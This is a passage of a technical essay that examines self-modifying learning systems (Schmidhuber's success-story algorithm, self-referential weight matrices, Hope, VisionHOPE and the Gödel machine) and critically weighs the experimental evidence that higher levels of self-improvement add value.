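| t = 700 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

At t = 1,000 the averages rise from top to bottom, so the procedure keeps both batches. At t = 1,400 the average since t = 700 is above the lifetime average but below the average since t = 400, so the procedure undoes the changes made since t = 700. It keeps the older batch because the average since t = 400 (0.265) is above the lifetime average (0.246).

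The batch of changes made at t = 400 may not keep passing the test. Between t = 1,000 and t = 1,400 the system earned only 45 points, or 0.11 per step. The average since t = 400 exceeds the lifetime average only while the lifetime average stays above 0.2, the rate before that batch. If reward keeps arriving at the slower pace, the lifetime average falls to 0.2 at about t = 2,140, and the older changes are undone too. This would happen even if the changes were excellent and the environment had simply become harder. Schmidhuber accepts this because a system without further information cannot tell a change in its task from a delayed effect of its own actions.

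The 1994 version runs the check after every instruction, unless a batch of changes is still open. The averages include time spent on learning and on undoing changes. Time spent undoing changes can make an older batch fail as well, so the procedure checks repeatedly. Undoing changes restores only the old probabilities; the system's working memory and environment stay as its earlier actions left them.

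### One test for every level

The procedure treats changes at every level the same way. Suppose the batch at t = 400 made a rewarding action more likely. Reward rises soon afterwards. Now suppose the batch instead made IncP more likely in a useful place, so that the system found the good change at t = 700 earlier than it otherwise would have. The batch at t = 400 produced little reward by itself, but its average covers everything after t = 400, including the reward that followed the later change. A modification can thus survive because of the later modifications it made possible, even if it acts two or three levels up. In Lu and colleagues' terms, selection on a long enough stretch of results gives the higher levels some of the feedback that they don't get from selection on present performance.

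But for the same reason, the test cannot show where a gain came from. A third possibility is that the batch at t = 400 did nothing, passed the early checks by luck, and then benefited from an unrelated good change at t = 700. All three possibilities can produce the same rewards at the same times. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the system never has proof that a particular modification caused an increase in reward. He thinks the damage need not be great, because a harmful change usually survives only when later changes outweigh it, and the system can still counteract it with further changes. His dissatisfaction with this kind of evidence was also one reason he developed the proof-based Gödel machine.

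The success-story condition requires reward to come in faster after each surviving change than after the previous one, but it sets no minimum for the difference. A hundred surviving changes could each raise the reward rate by less than the one before and still satisfy every inequality. In the worked model of the tower, this would be a score that keeps rising, but more and more slowly. The algorithm therefore filters out changes that seem to hurt, but does not guarantee that self-improvement speeds up.

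### Experiments in 1994

Schmidhuber first gave the system 30 variables and rewarded it for writing 0 into variable 0, 1 into variable 1, and so on. Every 1,000 time steps, it received one point for each correct variable, and then all the variables were reset to zero. Because variable 0 started out correct, the system got one point for doing nothing, and the maximum was 30. Each run lasted a billion steps, which took about half a day on a workstation of the time.

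With IncP and DecP switched off, the system averaged 1.41 points per evaluation and did not improve over the run. With them on, it averaged 18.7 over the whole run, including the early period when it performed poorly.

| Time steps (millions) | Current average, out of 30 | Saved changes on the stack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 66 |
| 400 | 19.3 | 131 |
| 500 | 20.7 | 143 |
| 1,000 | 23.7 | 185 |

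The system made 36,729 changes to its table in the first million steps and 9,045 in the second million, after which only 49 remained on the stack. The rate fell to around 4,000 changes per million steps by step ten million, but later rose to 6,600.

Some of the surviving changes altered how the system modified itself. At one point the stack held 167 entries, of which 5 had changed the probability of IncP in one cell and 8 had changed the probability of EndSelfMod in various cells. These 13 entries, about 8% of the stack on this narrow count, are direct evidence of modification above the base level, but the count does not measure how useful they were.

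The returns to further running time fell. The average rose by 9.1 points in the first 10 million steps and by 13.2 in the next 990 million. Some slowing is expected near the maximum of 30, but the system also closed a smaller share of the remaining gap as the run went on. It closed 13 per cent between 400 and 500 million steps, then averaged about 7 or 8 per cent per 100 million steps over the rest of the run. This is only one run, so the exact figures do not mean much.

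The second task was a maze on a 9-by-6 grid with seven blocked squares. The system received 100 points whenever it reached the goal, and then went back to the start. It could sense whether each of the four neighbouring squares was blocked, but had no direct information about its position. The shortest route takes 14 moves. Without self-modification, an average trip took 12,637 steps, and the fastest trip in a billion steps took 168. With self-modification, the average fell to 79.7 steps by the end, and the fastest trip took 22.

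Progress in the maze came in bursts. The record fell to 83 by step 2.75 million and then stayed there for over 5 million steps. Between about 8 and 10.5 million steps, the system broke the record six times and brought it down to 32, after which progress slowed again. The pattern was more extreme when Schmidhuber made the inputs unreliable. The system made one minor improvement in 533 million steps, then set 13 new records in about 100 million, as the number of surviving batches rose from 96 to 137.

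He interprets the bursts as "revolutionary" changes that helped smaller ones follow. If so, one self-modification made others easier to find. But a burst could also occur if the system got past a single obstacle in the task, such as a bad turn early in the route, and then found several easy improvements without getting better at improving itself. To distinguish these explanations, one could restart the system at the beginning of a burst with the probabilities of its self-modifying instructions frozen, and check whether it still set new records.

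Schmidhuber's comparison cannot settle this, because switching off IncP and DecP stops all learning in the table and leaves something close to a random program generator. The large difference therefore includes whatever the system gained at level 0 by making rewarding actions more likely, as well as anything it gained at higher levels. Measuring the return to a level would require a version that could adjust its ordinary actions but not its self-modifying ones, run for the same total number of steps.

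Schmidhuber did not present the results as a contest with other learning methods. He expected a conventional algorithm with suitable built-in knowledge to solve many toy problems faster, since a system that also searches for learning strategies has more to search through. Any advantage of such a system should appear over a long life in an environment with regularities that nobody has built into it. This is the same trade-off as in the break-even example.

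### The maze with keys and doors

In 1997 Schmidhuber and his colleagues applied self-modifying policies and the success-story algorithm to a harder maze with two agents, two keys and two doors. The first agent to reach the south-east corner received a reward of 5, and the other received 3. A trial took about 300,000 steps at the start and eventually about 5,000. Schmidhuber attributes the whole reduction to recursive self-modification.

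A sixtyfold reduction is impressive when reward is so rare. In the simple maze of 1994, an untrained system reached the goal about 24 times as often per step. The success-story algorithm can work with such rare reward because it needs only the total reward so far and the time, not examples of correct behaviour. The two figures measure performance only at the start and at the end, so they do not show how much faster the agents would have learned a new maze, or whether they found later improvements more quickly than earlier ones.

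Schmidhuber's later Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (2002) gives a clearer idea of how much one extra level can help. It solves a series of problems by searching through possible programs, and a candidate program can change the probabilities that guide the rest of its own search. Schmidhuber first trained it on 30 simple language tasks (writing a number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s), then gave it the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between pegs. The program that solved the puzzle began by making the instructions of an earlier solution more likely.

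That opening had a probability of 0.003, and the rest of the solution had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁸ given the opening, so the whole solution had a probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹¹. Without the opening, the rest would have had a probability of 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The search was therefore roughly 2,000 times as likely to find the version that first adjusted the search as the version that did not, and Schmidhuber gives the resulting speed-up as a factor of 1,000. Both the language tasks and the puzzle have recursive solutions, so the earlier program was unusually relevant. The speed-up comes from a single adjustment of the search, and he gives no figure for adjusting how the search makes adjustments.

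## Neural networks that rewrite their own weights

An ordinary neural network cannot read its own weights or control how they change. Shortly before he developed the self-modifying policy, Schmidhuber worked out how a network could do both. A fully connected network of n units has roughly n² weights. It cannot have a separate output for changing each weight, because every added output brings more weights, so any self-referential network has to control many weights with few signals.

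### The 1992–93 network

Schmidhuber (1993), in *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*, solved this by giving every connection a binary address. In a recurrent network with 1,000 connections, ten binary digits are enough to identify any of them, so ten "analysing" outputs give the address of a weight to read and ten "modifying" outputs give the address of a weight to change. One more output, Δ, sets the size of the change. A special input called val receives the value of the weight just read, and others called eval receive the errors in the network's latest answers.

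At each time step, the network first computes the activity of all its units from its current weights and the previous activity. Suppose the analysing outputs now show 0000010110 (connection 22), the modifying outputs show 1100100000 (connection 800), and Δ is −0.3. Weight 800 then falls by 0.3. At the next step, the network receives the value of weight 22 at val and the error in the current answer at the eval inputs. If connection 800 leads to one of the modifying outputs, the change also affects which weights the network alters later.

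For every weight w, the rule is

w(t+1) = w(t) + Δ(t) · g(‖adr(w) − mod(t)‖²)

Here adr(w) is the weight's address, mod(t) is the pattern on the modifying outputs, and g is close to 1 when the two match and close to 0 otherwise. Because g is smooth, a training program can calculate how a small change in any starting weight would have affected later errors. Gradient descent then adjusts the starting weights to reduce the total error over a sequence of inputs, and the network itself makes all later changes to its weights.

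This calculation takes a lot of computing because the program has to track how every current weight depends on every starting weight. For 1,000 connections, that means tracking a million numbers. The work per time step grows as n² log n, where n is now the number of connections, so doubling the connections more than quadruples the work.

In *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight Change Algorithm* (1993), Schmidhuber calls the design a thought experiment and leaves experiments for the future. He argues that, given enough units and time, such a network can compute any computable rule that turns weights and errors into weight changes. This establishes that the network could represent these rules, but not that gradient descent would find one better than gradient descent itself.

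Schmidhuber also acknowledged that the network could not change the rule that algorithms leading to better evaluations must always win over others. His main criticism of his own method was that it discards the final weights after each training sequence, so the network's own improvements do not carry over to the next one. He suggested testing the final weights against the best earlier ones and keeping them if they did better. Almost thirty years later, researchers used a similar idea to do without the outside optimiser.

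### A matrix that writes to itself

Changing one weight at a time is slow. In the same period, Schmidhuber worked on fast weight programmers, in which one network changes all the weights of another at once. It uses an outer product, which multiplies every element of one vector by every element of another, so two vectors of 100 numbers specify 10,000 changes. In DeltaNet, a modern version, a slow matrix turns each input into a key, a value, a query and a learning rate. The key determines where to write in a second, fast matrix, the value is what to write, and the query determines what to read out. The fast matrix changes with every input, but the slow matrix stays fixed after training. Researchers have also built systems in which a third network programs the slow matrix, but then the third network's weights stay fixed.

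Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, merged the slow and fast matrices into one. At each step, the matrix W receives an input x and produces an output y, a key k, a query q and a learning rate β:

y, k, q, β = Wφ(x)

v̄ = Wφ(k)

v = Wφ(q)

W ← W + σ(β)(v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

The function φ can turn a vector into positive numbers that add up to one, σ keeps the learning rate between 0 and 1, and ⊗ is the outer product. The second line looks up what the matrix currently returns for the key, and the third does the same for the query. The last line changes the matrix to move its output for the key towards its output for the query. This is a delta rule, in which the change is proportional to the gap between a target and the present value. The rows that produce k, q and β are part of W, so the update can change them as well.

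A full matrix of this kind has at least four rows, but a 2×2 matrix is enough to show the principle if we leave out φ and σ and fix the key and query. Let the first row produce the output and the second row the learning rate:

W = [0.2  0.8; 0.5  0.9]

The input is (1, 0), so the output is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.5. Let the key be (1, 0) as well, and the query (0, 1). The key retrieves the first column, (0.2, 0.5), and the query retrieves the second, (0.8, 0.9). The difference is (0.6, 0.4), and half of it is (0.3, 0.2). The outer product with the key adds this to the first column only:

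W = [0.5  0.8; 0.7  0.9]

If the same input arrives again, the output is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.7, so the next update closes 70 per cent of the remaining gap instead of 50.

| Updates so far | Output | Learning rate | Output with the rate frozen at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

The matrix learns faster because it has changed its own learning rate. But the rate rises by less each time and can never pass 0.9, the number in the second column from the start. The full version is less constrained, since its keys and queries change too, but its starting numbers also have to come from outside it.

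### Does it beat a learner with a fixed rule?

Irie and colleagues first tried the matrix on few-shot classification, in which a network sees one or five labelled pictures from each of five new classes and then classifies another picture. DeltaNet is the most useful comparison because it also learns from the examples as they arrive but cannot change the matrix that directs its learning. With one example per class, both scored 47.0 per cent on Mini-ImageNet, a set of colour photographs. With five, DeltaNet scored 62.7 and the self-referential matrix 61.4. On handwritten characters, DeltaNet scored 97.2 and the self-referential matrix 97.4. The self-referential model used its weights more efficiently, with 3.6 million on Mini-ImageNet against DeltaNet's 5.5 million, but the ability to change its own learning rule did not make it more accurate.

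Irie and colleagues expected the self-referential matrix to have a bigger advantage when the task changes, since it could then adapt how it adapts. They showed the networks a stream of characters followed by a stream of photographs, and gave the correct label for each picture one step late. The self-referential matrix scored 53.3 per cent on the photographs and DeltaNet scored 50.4. The gap widened slightly, from 2.5 points on the second picture of each class to 3.2 on the tenth.

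However, the gain may have little to do with the change of task. The self-referential matrix was still 2.8 points ahead on the photographs when they came first, before the task had changed. On the characters, its lead was 0.1 points when they came first and 0.7 when they came second, which is at best weak evidence that it adapts better to change.

In their reinforcement-learning experiment, Irie and colleagues included a version of the network without self-modification. They trained each network on six video games at once for 300 million steps, using 200 levels of each game, and tested it on new levels. The scores below combine the six games on a common scale.

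| Network | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, no memory | 22.5 | 16.4 |
| Self-referential matrix without self-modification | 27.0 | 15.3 |
| DeltaNet | 35.0 | 18.6 |
| Self-referential matrix | 34.6 | 20.0 |

On new game levels, self-modification raised the score from 15.3 to 20.0. But switching it off removes all learning within a game, including the kind that DeltaNet does with a fixed rule, and DeltaNet achieves 3.3 points of that 4.7-point gain. The remaining 1.4 points are the closest estimate here of the return to the next level of learning to learn, and they are smaller than the standard deviation of either score (1.7 and 1.8). DeltaNet also ran faster, at about 2,300 steps per second compared with about 1,700 for the self-referential matrix, so it could have trained on 35 per cent more steps in the same time.

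Most of the gain from self-modification came from two games, Bigfish and Starpilot. In Bigfish, the version without self-modification did about as well as the full version when each trained on that game alone. When each trained on all six games, the full version scored 9.0 on new Bigfish levels and the version without self-modification scored 4.7. This fits the idea that self-modification helps a network adjust to whichever game it is playing.

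The changes also had to accumulate, since the score on new levels fell to 16.1 when Irie and colleagues reset the matrix every 50 steps. It is less clear what the matrix did to its own learning rule. Its learning rates stayed between 0.50 and 0.65, so it hardly used the mechanism in the 2×2 example, but it could also have changed its keys and queries.

Irie and colleagues also tested a version of DeltaNet that kept its fast matrix but replaced the fixed slow matrix above it with a self-referential one. This adds modifiable levels to a learner that already works, with a similar number of weights. On four games in which the player sees only a small area, the average score on training levels rose from 51.8 to 59.0. On new levels, it rose from 38.0 to 38.5, with standard deviations of 4.1 and 3.2. The extra flexibility clearly helped on the training levels, but there is no good evidence that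 it helped on new ones. Irie and colleagues call the result preliminary and leave tasks designed to measure self-improvement for later work.

### The optimiser outside the network

The main objection to calling these networks self-referential learners is that an ordinary optimiser still chooses their starting weights, and so remains a fixed top level of learning. In the experiments of Irie and colleagues, the optimiser Adam adjusts the initial matrix W₀ over hundreds of thousands of steps or more. At the start of each episode, the matrix resets to W₀ and loses every change it has made to itself. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), which uses the same kind of matrix in place of a Transformer's attention layers, describes W₀ as the only trainable part of the layer and as the code for its "seed self-modification algorithm".

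Kirsch and Schmidhuber showed that an ordinary recurrent network can simulate, in its activations, the changes a self-referential network makes to its own weights. So even if those changes matter more than the network's starting point, any advantage of self-reference under an optimiser would lie in making some functions easier to learn.

Training also favours only self-modifications that improve performance over the sequences used in training. Irie and colleagues warn that in the long run the changes are not guaranteed to preserve the objective for which the network was trained. Training does not test what happens when a network keeps rewriting itself for much longer than a training episode.

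### Selection in place of an optimiser

Kirsch and Schmidhuber use a method they call fitness monotonic execution instead of an optimiser. A network with random weights runs for 1,000 steps, modifying itself as it goes, and the program stores the result as a new candidate. The program then picks a stored candidate to run next, choosing better performers more often. Two runs of the same candidate can end differently because the network's actions are partly random, so the candidates form a branching tree in which better performers produce more descendants.

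The program sorts candidates into 100 bands by performance and keeps the 100 most recent in each, so that many poor candidates don't crowd out a few good ones. A tree can explore several histories at once, which also suits parallel hardware, whereas the success-story algorithm keeps only one.

The networks were small, with three self-referential layers of 32 units, and the tasks were simple. In the first, a network had to choose between two arms, one of which always gave a reward of 1 and the other 0. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, it always chose the rewarding arm. Kirsch and Schmidhuber compared this with hill climbing, which replaces the self-modifications with random noise and keeps the best result. Hill climbing did equally well, so this task gives no reason to prefer self-modification.

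The second task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. This time, the self-modifying networks improved faster than hill climbing, even though Kirsch and Schmidhuber had tuned the amount of noise hill climbing used. The best policy kept the pole up for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber suggest that the method selected for good ways of self-modifying as well as for good policies, so that earlier changes made later ones more useful.

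That would be a real return to a higher level, but there is a simpler explanation. Hill climbing shifts every weight independently, whereas an outer product changes many weights together in response to the network's latest input. Such changes might work better than noise from the first round, even if the network never gets better at making them. One could test this by copying the rows that produce keys, queries and learning rates from a late candidate into a fresh network, then checking whether that network improves faster than one with random rows.

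In the third task, the two arms swapped payouts at random intervals. Networks that received the reward as an input learned to switch arms after a swap, and networks without that input did not. So selection can produce a network that learns while it runs, without anyone specifying a learning rule. The experiment did not test whether these networks became better at learning over time.

The selection rule, the wiring of the network and the form of the update all stay fixed. Kirsch and Schmidhuber note that networks could in future add or remove their own units, because selection does not need gradients. The selection rule, which is much simpler than Adam, would then be the main fixed part of the software. However, selection gets only a score from each run, while a gradient gives a direction for every weight. Kirsch and Schmidhuber describe their tests as minimal, and balancing a pole for 100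 steps is far simpler than what networks trained by gradient descent can do.

### Hope

The larger systems since then have kept the outside optimiser. *Nested Learning* presents Hope, a self-modifying language model from Google researchers. Hope extends Titans, an earlier model whose memory is a small neural network that keeps training while the model reads. In Titans, fixed matrices turn each word into a key, a value, a learning rate and a retention factor, which sets how much of the old memory to keep. Hope replaces these matrices with small networks that also train as the model reads.

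Each of Hope's memories M produces its own training target by passing the current value v through itself:

v̂ = M(v)

It then takes a gradient step towards returning v̂ when it receives the key k. This resembles the update of Irie and colleagues, where the matrix also generates its own target. The outer loop still sets the starting state of every memory, and the matrix that produces queries stays fixed while the model reads.

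Hope also limits how often its learning rule changes. If every word changed the rule for processing the next one, the model could not process many words in parallel, which would slow it down. It therefore divides the text into chunks and computes all the keys, values and learning rates for each chunk from the memories as they stood before that chunk. A change to the learning rule takes effect only in the next chunk, so the model modifies itself fewer times per text when chunks are longer.

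With 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged 58.0 per cent on a set of reasoning and language tests, against 56.8 for Titans and 53.4 for a strong Transformer. Its lead over Titans was 1.2 points at this size and 0.6 points at 760 million parameters, but the larger models also trained on more text. Hope also differs from Titans in having a chain of memory blocks that update at different speeds. The researchers tested Hope's parts by changing one at a time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The table's perplexity for Titans is the average of its scores on two text collections, and Hope's figure matches the same calculation.

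| Version | Perplexity | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hope | 12.24 | 58.1 |
| Keys from a fixed matrix | 13.77 | 56.9 |
| Values from a fixed matrix | 13.90 | 55.1 |
| Queries from a fixed matrix | 12.19 | 57.4 |
| No multi-speed memory | 13.04 | 57.3 |
| Titans | 13.51 | 56.8 |

Fixing Hope's matrix for values lowers accuracy by 3 points and raises perplexity by 14 per cent. This makes the model worse than Titans, which uses fixed matrices for everything and has no multi-speed memory. A part can be essential to a design built around it without adding that much to a different design. Hope's whole advantage over Titans is 1.2 points, so the gain from making the learning rule modifiable is probably closer to 1.2 points than to 3. The row for queries is hard to interpret because the paper's equations already have a fixed matrix there.

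### More levels, or more speeds?

The same researchers also varied the number of levels. They took existing Llama language models, converted some of their layers into memory blocks that update at different speeds, and tested how well they could learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their context. When the models learned only one of the languages, the versions with extra levels did as well as or better than the original. When they learned one language after the other, the original forgot most of what it had read. Each added level reduced the forgetting, and the model with three extra levels almost matched the original's results on each language separately. More levels also helped on questions about long documents.

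These gains continued up to the third added level, which is further than the simplest form of the tower model would suggest for short tasks. However, these levels differ only in how often they update. A slow memory block above a fast one retains information for longer but doesn't necessarily improve how the fast one learns. The two-language tests mostly measure forgetting, so longer retention alone should improve the results. The Llama versions also lacked Hope's self-modifying component, and the comparison did not hold memory or computation equal.

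Self-modification may also help a network keep track of a changing state, a benefit that accuracy on ordinary text does not reveal. On a set of artificial languages, some of which require this ability, Hope and the self-referential matrix of Irie and colleagues scored 100 per cent on every test. DeltaNet scored zero on two of the languages, and the Transformer failed on those two and on parity. But an LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997 with fixed weights, also scored 100 per cent throughout. The nonlinear feedback from one step to the next seems to be what helps. Self-modification provides this feedback, but a network can have it without modifying itself. Hope's practical advantage over the LSTM and the self-referential matrix is that it can train in parallel.

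### Removing self-modification from a vision model

*VisionHOPE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied Hope's self-modifying part to images and tested more cleanly what that part adds. The network scans a picture in four directions while updating five memories, one each for content, keys, values, learning rate and retention. Its learning rule can change after each row or column. In the test, the content memory kept learning in every version, but the other four could be frozen in their trained state. The rest of the network and the training procedure stayed the same.

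| Version | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|
| All five memories adapt | 82.3 |
| Learning rate and retention frozen | 82.0 |
| Keys and values frozen | 81.9 |
| All four frozen | 81.7 |

Letting the learning rule change within an image thus raises accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, which means about 3 per cent fewer errors. Scanning in four directions instead of one adds slightly more, 0.7 points. The comparison gives one accuracy per version and no measure of variation between training runs, so the smaller differences could partly be noise. Still, the 0.6-point gain agrees reasonably well with VisionHOPE's lead over rival networks that learn within an image by a fixed rule. The plain version beats the best of these by 0.5 to 0.7 points at three sizes. In a more elaborate architecture, the lead is only 0.1 to 0.3 points.

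All five memories also return to their trained starting values before the next image, so an improved learning rule can help only during the rest of the current scan. The worked model showed that a weak higher level can seem almost useless over ten steps but matter over a hundred. These results neither rule out nor support a similar effect in a learner that keeps its changes from one image to the next.

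Self-modification over long periods would also have to remain stable. Each memory helps to set the size of its own next update, so one oversized change can cause a larger one. When Peng and colleagues removed their limit on the step size, the numbers in the network diverged early in training. With the limit, every update multiplies a memory by a matrix T that cannot enlarge it:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁Tₜ, with ‖Tₜ‖ < 1

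If the network retains 0.9 of its old memory, for example, the self-generated part of the update must have a strength below 0.1. A network that retains more of its memory can therefore rewrite less of it at each step. The proof for the step-by-step version shows that no memory can be larger at the end of a scan than at the start. The network needs this limit on the size of its weights to train at all. The weights can still become more useful, because a matrix with smaller numbers can contain a better learning rule.

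## The Gödel machine and rewrites backed by proof

The self-modifying systems described so far evaluate a change by its results, or not at all. The success-story algorithm, for instance, tests a change only after it has taken effect, so a harmful change can do damage before the test. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a system that can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after finding a mathematical proof that the rewrite is worth making. The Gödel machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to their own provability.

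### The parts of the machine

The initial software has two main parts that run side by side. The problem solver deals with the environment and can be any program, such as an ordinary reinforcement learner that steers a robot. The proof searcher looks for ways to rewrite the software. In an interview, Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink, who worked on an implementation with Schmidhuber, adds a scheduler that divides the running time between the two. The searcher can rewrite the scheduler too.

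The proof searcher works from axioms, which are statements it may use without proof. Some are the standard rules of arithmetic and probability, and the rest describe the machine and its situation.

| Subject of the axioms | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | The instruction counter rises by one at each step unless a certain bit signals a jump |
| Rewards and costs | Total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain two-bit input is 11 |
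| Environment | The current input always reveals the full state of the environment |
| Initial software | Bits 7 to 9 of the memory were 010 at the start |
| Utility | The goal is the highest expected total reward |

The software can contain a description of itself without circularity, because a program can include a routine that prints the entire program.

The usual utility function is the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life:

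u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is everything in the machine's memory, Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at each step and T is the last step. Computing takes time that the machine could have spent earning reward, so u already accounts for the time spent searching for proofs.

### One rewrite

The searcher tries out small programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. A technique can add an axiom to the current proof, apply a rule of logic to earlier lines, or add an observation of the machine's memory with the time at which it was true. It has no way to add an invalid line, so checking a finished proof is trivial. The technique also writes a candidate program called switchprog, which would carry out the rewrite. The search succeeds when the last line of the proof is a target theorem:

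u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

A checking routine then confirms that t₁ is still in the future and sets a bit called switchbit from 0 to 1. Once t₁ has passed, it transfers control to switchprog, which can overwrite everything except a few parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock. The proof has to specify a time because the machine keeps changing during the search.

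The right-hand side of the target theorem is stricter than it first appears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine has a million steps left and earns 0.01 points per step. A candidate rewrite A would raise the rate to 0.015. If the search continues for another 200,000 steps, it will find a rewrite B that raises the rate to 0.02.

| Course of action | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Never rewrite anything | 10,000 |
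| Install A, which deletes the proof searcher | 15,000 |
| Keep searching, then install B | 18,000 |
| Install A, which keeps the proof searcher, then install B | 19,000 |

A's target theorem is true if A leaves the searcher intact. If A deletes the searcher, the theorem is false because not switching is worth 18,000, even though A earns 50 per cent more than no rewrite at all. Schmidhuber notes that a proof only has to show which total is larger, without calculating either, but this still requires proving something about what the search would find later.

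### What the theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem assumes that the utility function can be written down formally and that the axioms are consistent. Under these conditions, whenever the machine executes a switchprog because it has proved a target theorem, doing so has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one. The proof is short. The alternative to switching is to continue the search, and the value of continuing already includes every switchprog the search might find later, so the machine cannot adopt one switchprog when waiting for another would have higher utility.

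"Global" here means relative to the axioms and the initial search, so the comparison leaves out any rewrite that search would never reach, however good. Consistent axioms can also be wrong about, say, how long a robot's battery lasts, and a valid proof from them could then justify a harmful rewrite. The guarantee holds in the real world only if the axioms are also true.

Schmidhuber considers the collapse of all meta-levels into one to be one of the design's most important features. A stack of learners needs a separate test for each level, but a Gödel machine needs only one comparison because its utility function counts reward until the end of its life. If a rewrite speeds up the proof searcher, its value lies in the rewrites that the faster searcher will find, and in whatever those rewrites make possible. A proof that the first rewrite is worthwhile must therefore account for the later ones.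 The success-story test covers all levels in much the same way, except that it uses rewards already received.

So the collapse removes the need for a separate test at each level, but it does not show that the higher levels contribute anything. The theorem holds whether a machine rewrites its proof searcher a thousand times, improves only its problem solver, or never finds a proof. Like the success-story condition, it sets no minimum gain, so it is compatible with any exponent p in the worked model's loop. Schmidhuber describes environments in which the best rewrite deletes the proof searcher, because repeating one simple action as fast as possible earns the highest reward.

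The value of a rewrite also depends on how long the machine has left to use it. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a life of 100 years that spends 10 of them building faster hardware. If it gets no reward while building and its reward is otherwise proportional to its speed, the new hardware has to be just over 11 per cent faster to increase its total reward. A machine with only 20 years left would need hardware more than twice as fast.

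### The search for the first proof

The theorem holds for any initial proof searcher. The one Schmidhuber proposes gives each proof technique w a probability P(w), which falls as the technique gets longer. If the programming language has K instructions and the technique is l instructions long, this probability can be K⁻ˡ. The search proceeds in phases, and in phase i it runs each technique whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱP(w) steps.

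For example, a technique with a probability of 1 in 1,000 gets one step in phase 10 and about 1,049 steps in phase 20. If it needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, it succeeds in phase 20. By then, the whole search has taken at most about 2.1 million steps.

If a technique needs f(k) steps for a problem of difficulty k, the search needs at most a constant multiple of f(k)/P(w). The factor 1/P(w) does not depend on k, so the search time grows no faster with difficulty than the best technique's time. This is what "optimal up to a constant factor" means. But the factor can be enormous. The table assumes a language of 50 instructions, a technique that needs 1,000 steps, and a computer that executes a billion steps per second.

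| Length of the technique | 1/P(w) | Approximate search time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 instructions | 3 × 10⁸ | 5 minutes |
| 10 instructions | 10¹⁷ | 3,100 years |
| 20 instructions | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10²⁰ years |

Schmidhuber makes the same complaint about earlier universal methods by Leonid Levin and Marcus Hutter. He estimates that their constant slowdowns are typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Their search procedures are fixed, so the slowdown is permanent. A Gödel machine can reduce the constant by rewriting its searcher, which is an advantage of self-reference, but it has to find the first such rewrite with the original searcher and its original slowdown. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, an overview of the field, Schmidhuber (2007) acknowledged that large initial overheads kept such methods from being practical. *Gödel Machines* ends with the question of which useful theorems people should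 supply in advance, so that the searcher does not have to prove them from scratch.

Later proofs could take much less time to find. Schmidhuber suggests combining the searcher with his Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which would spend half its time on techniques that begin with the last successful one. Suppose the next proof needs a technique of 20 instructions, but 15 of them already exist in an earlier technique that two instructions can call. The search then has to find only seven instructions, and the factor falls from 10³⁴ to 8 × 10¹¹. Returns could therefore rise from round to round, but they could also fall, because the search tends to find short proofs first and may leave only long ones. Neither the optimality theorem nor the bound on search time determines which effect is stronger.

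Michael Zhang, a machine-learning researcher, says that assuming a searcher that can compute expected utility "almost feels like cheating". He reasons that if a Gödel machine would give us general intelligence, building one must be at least as hard as achieving general intelligence. The searcher does not strictly have to compute utilities, only to compare them. But Zhang is right that the searcher is the hard part, since the problem solver can start out as almost anything.

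### Improvements without proofs

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some of these statements may be target theorems, and a Gödel machine must ignore the improvements they describe even if it has unlimited computing power. A machine with limited computing power also misses every improvement whose proof it cannot find in time, which is probably a more serious loss.

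Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, humans cannot do much either. But human programmers rarely prove that a change will help. They try it on a copy and keep it if the copy does better. Schmidhuber lists experiments among a Gödel machine's possible rewrites, so it could run trials too, but unlike a programmer, it would first have to prove that a trial is worth running.

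Another objection rests on Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has some non-trivial property, such as performing better than a given standard. Schmidhuber answers that the theorem concerns infinite classes of functions, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. This seems fair, since the machine needs to find only some provable improvements and doesn't have to evaluate every program. But the answer doesn't show how many provable improvements there are.

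Relaxing the target theorem from "better than not switching" to "at least as good", as Schmidhuber allows, can permit more rewrites. Some rewrites may then bring no gain, so a long series of them would not be evidence of progress.

### Trusting the next version's proofs

Löb's theorem creates a more specific difficulty when the rewrite affects the proof searcher. By this theorem, if a formal system T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" for some statement φ, then T can already prove φ. Let φ be the false statement 0 = 1. If T could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 is true", it could also prove 0 = 1 and would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove, as a general rule, that whatever it proves is true.

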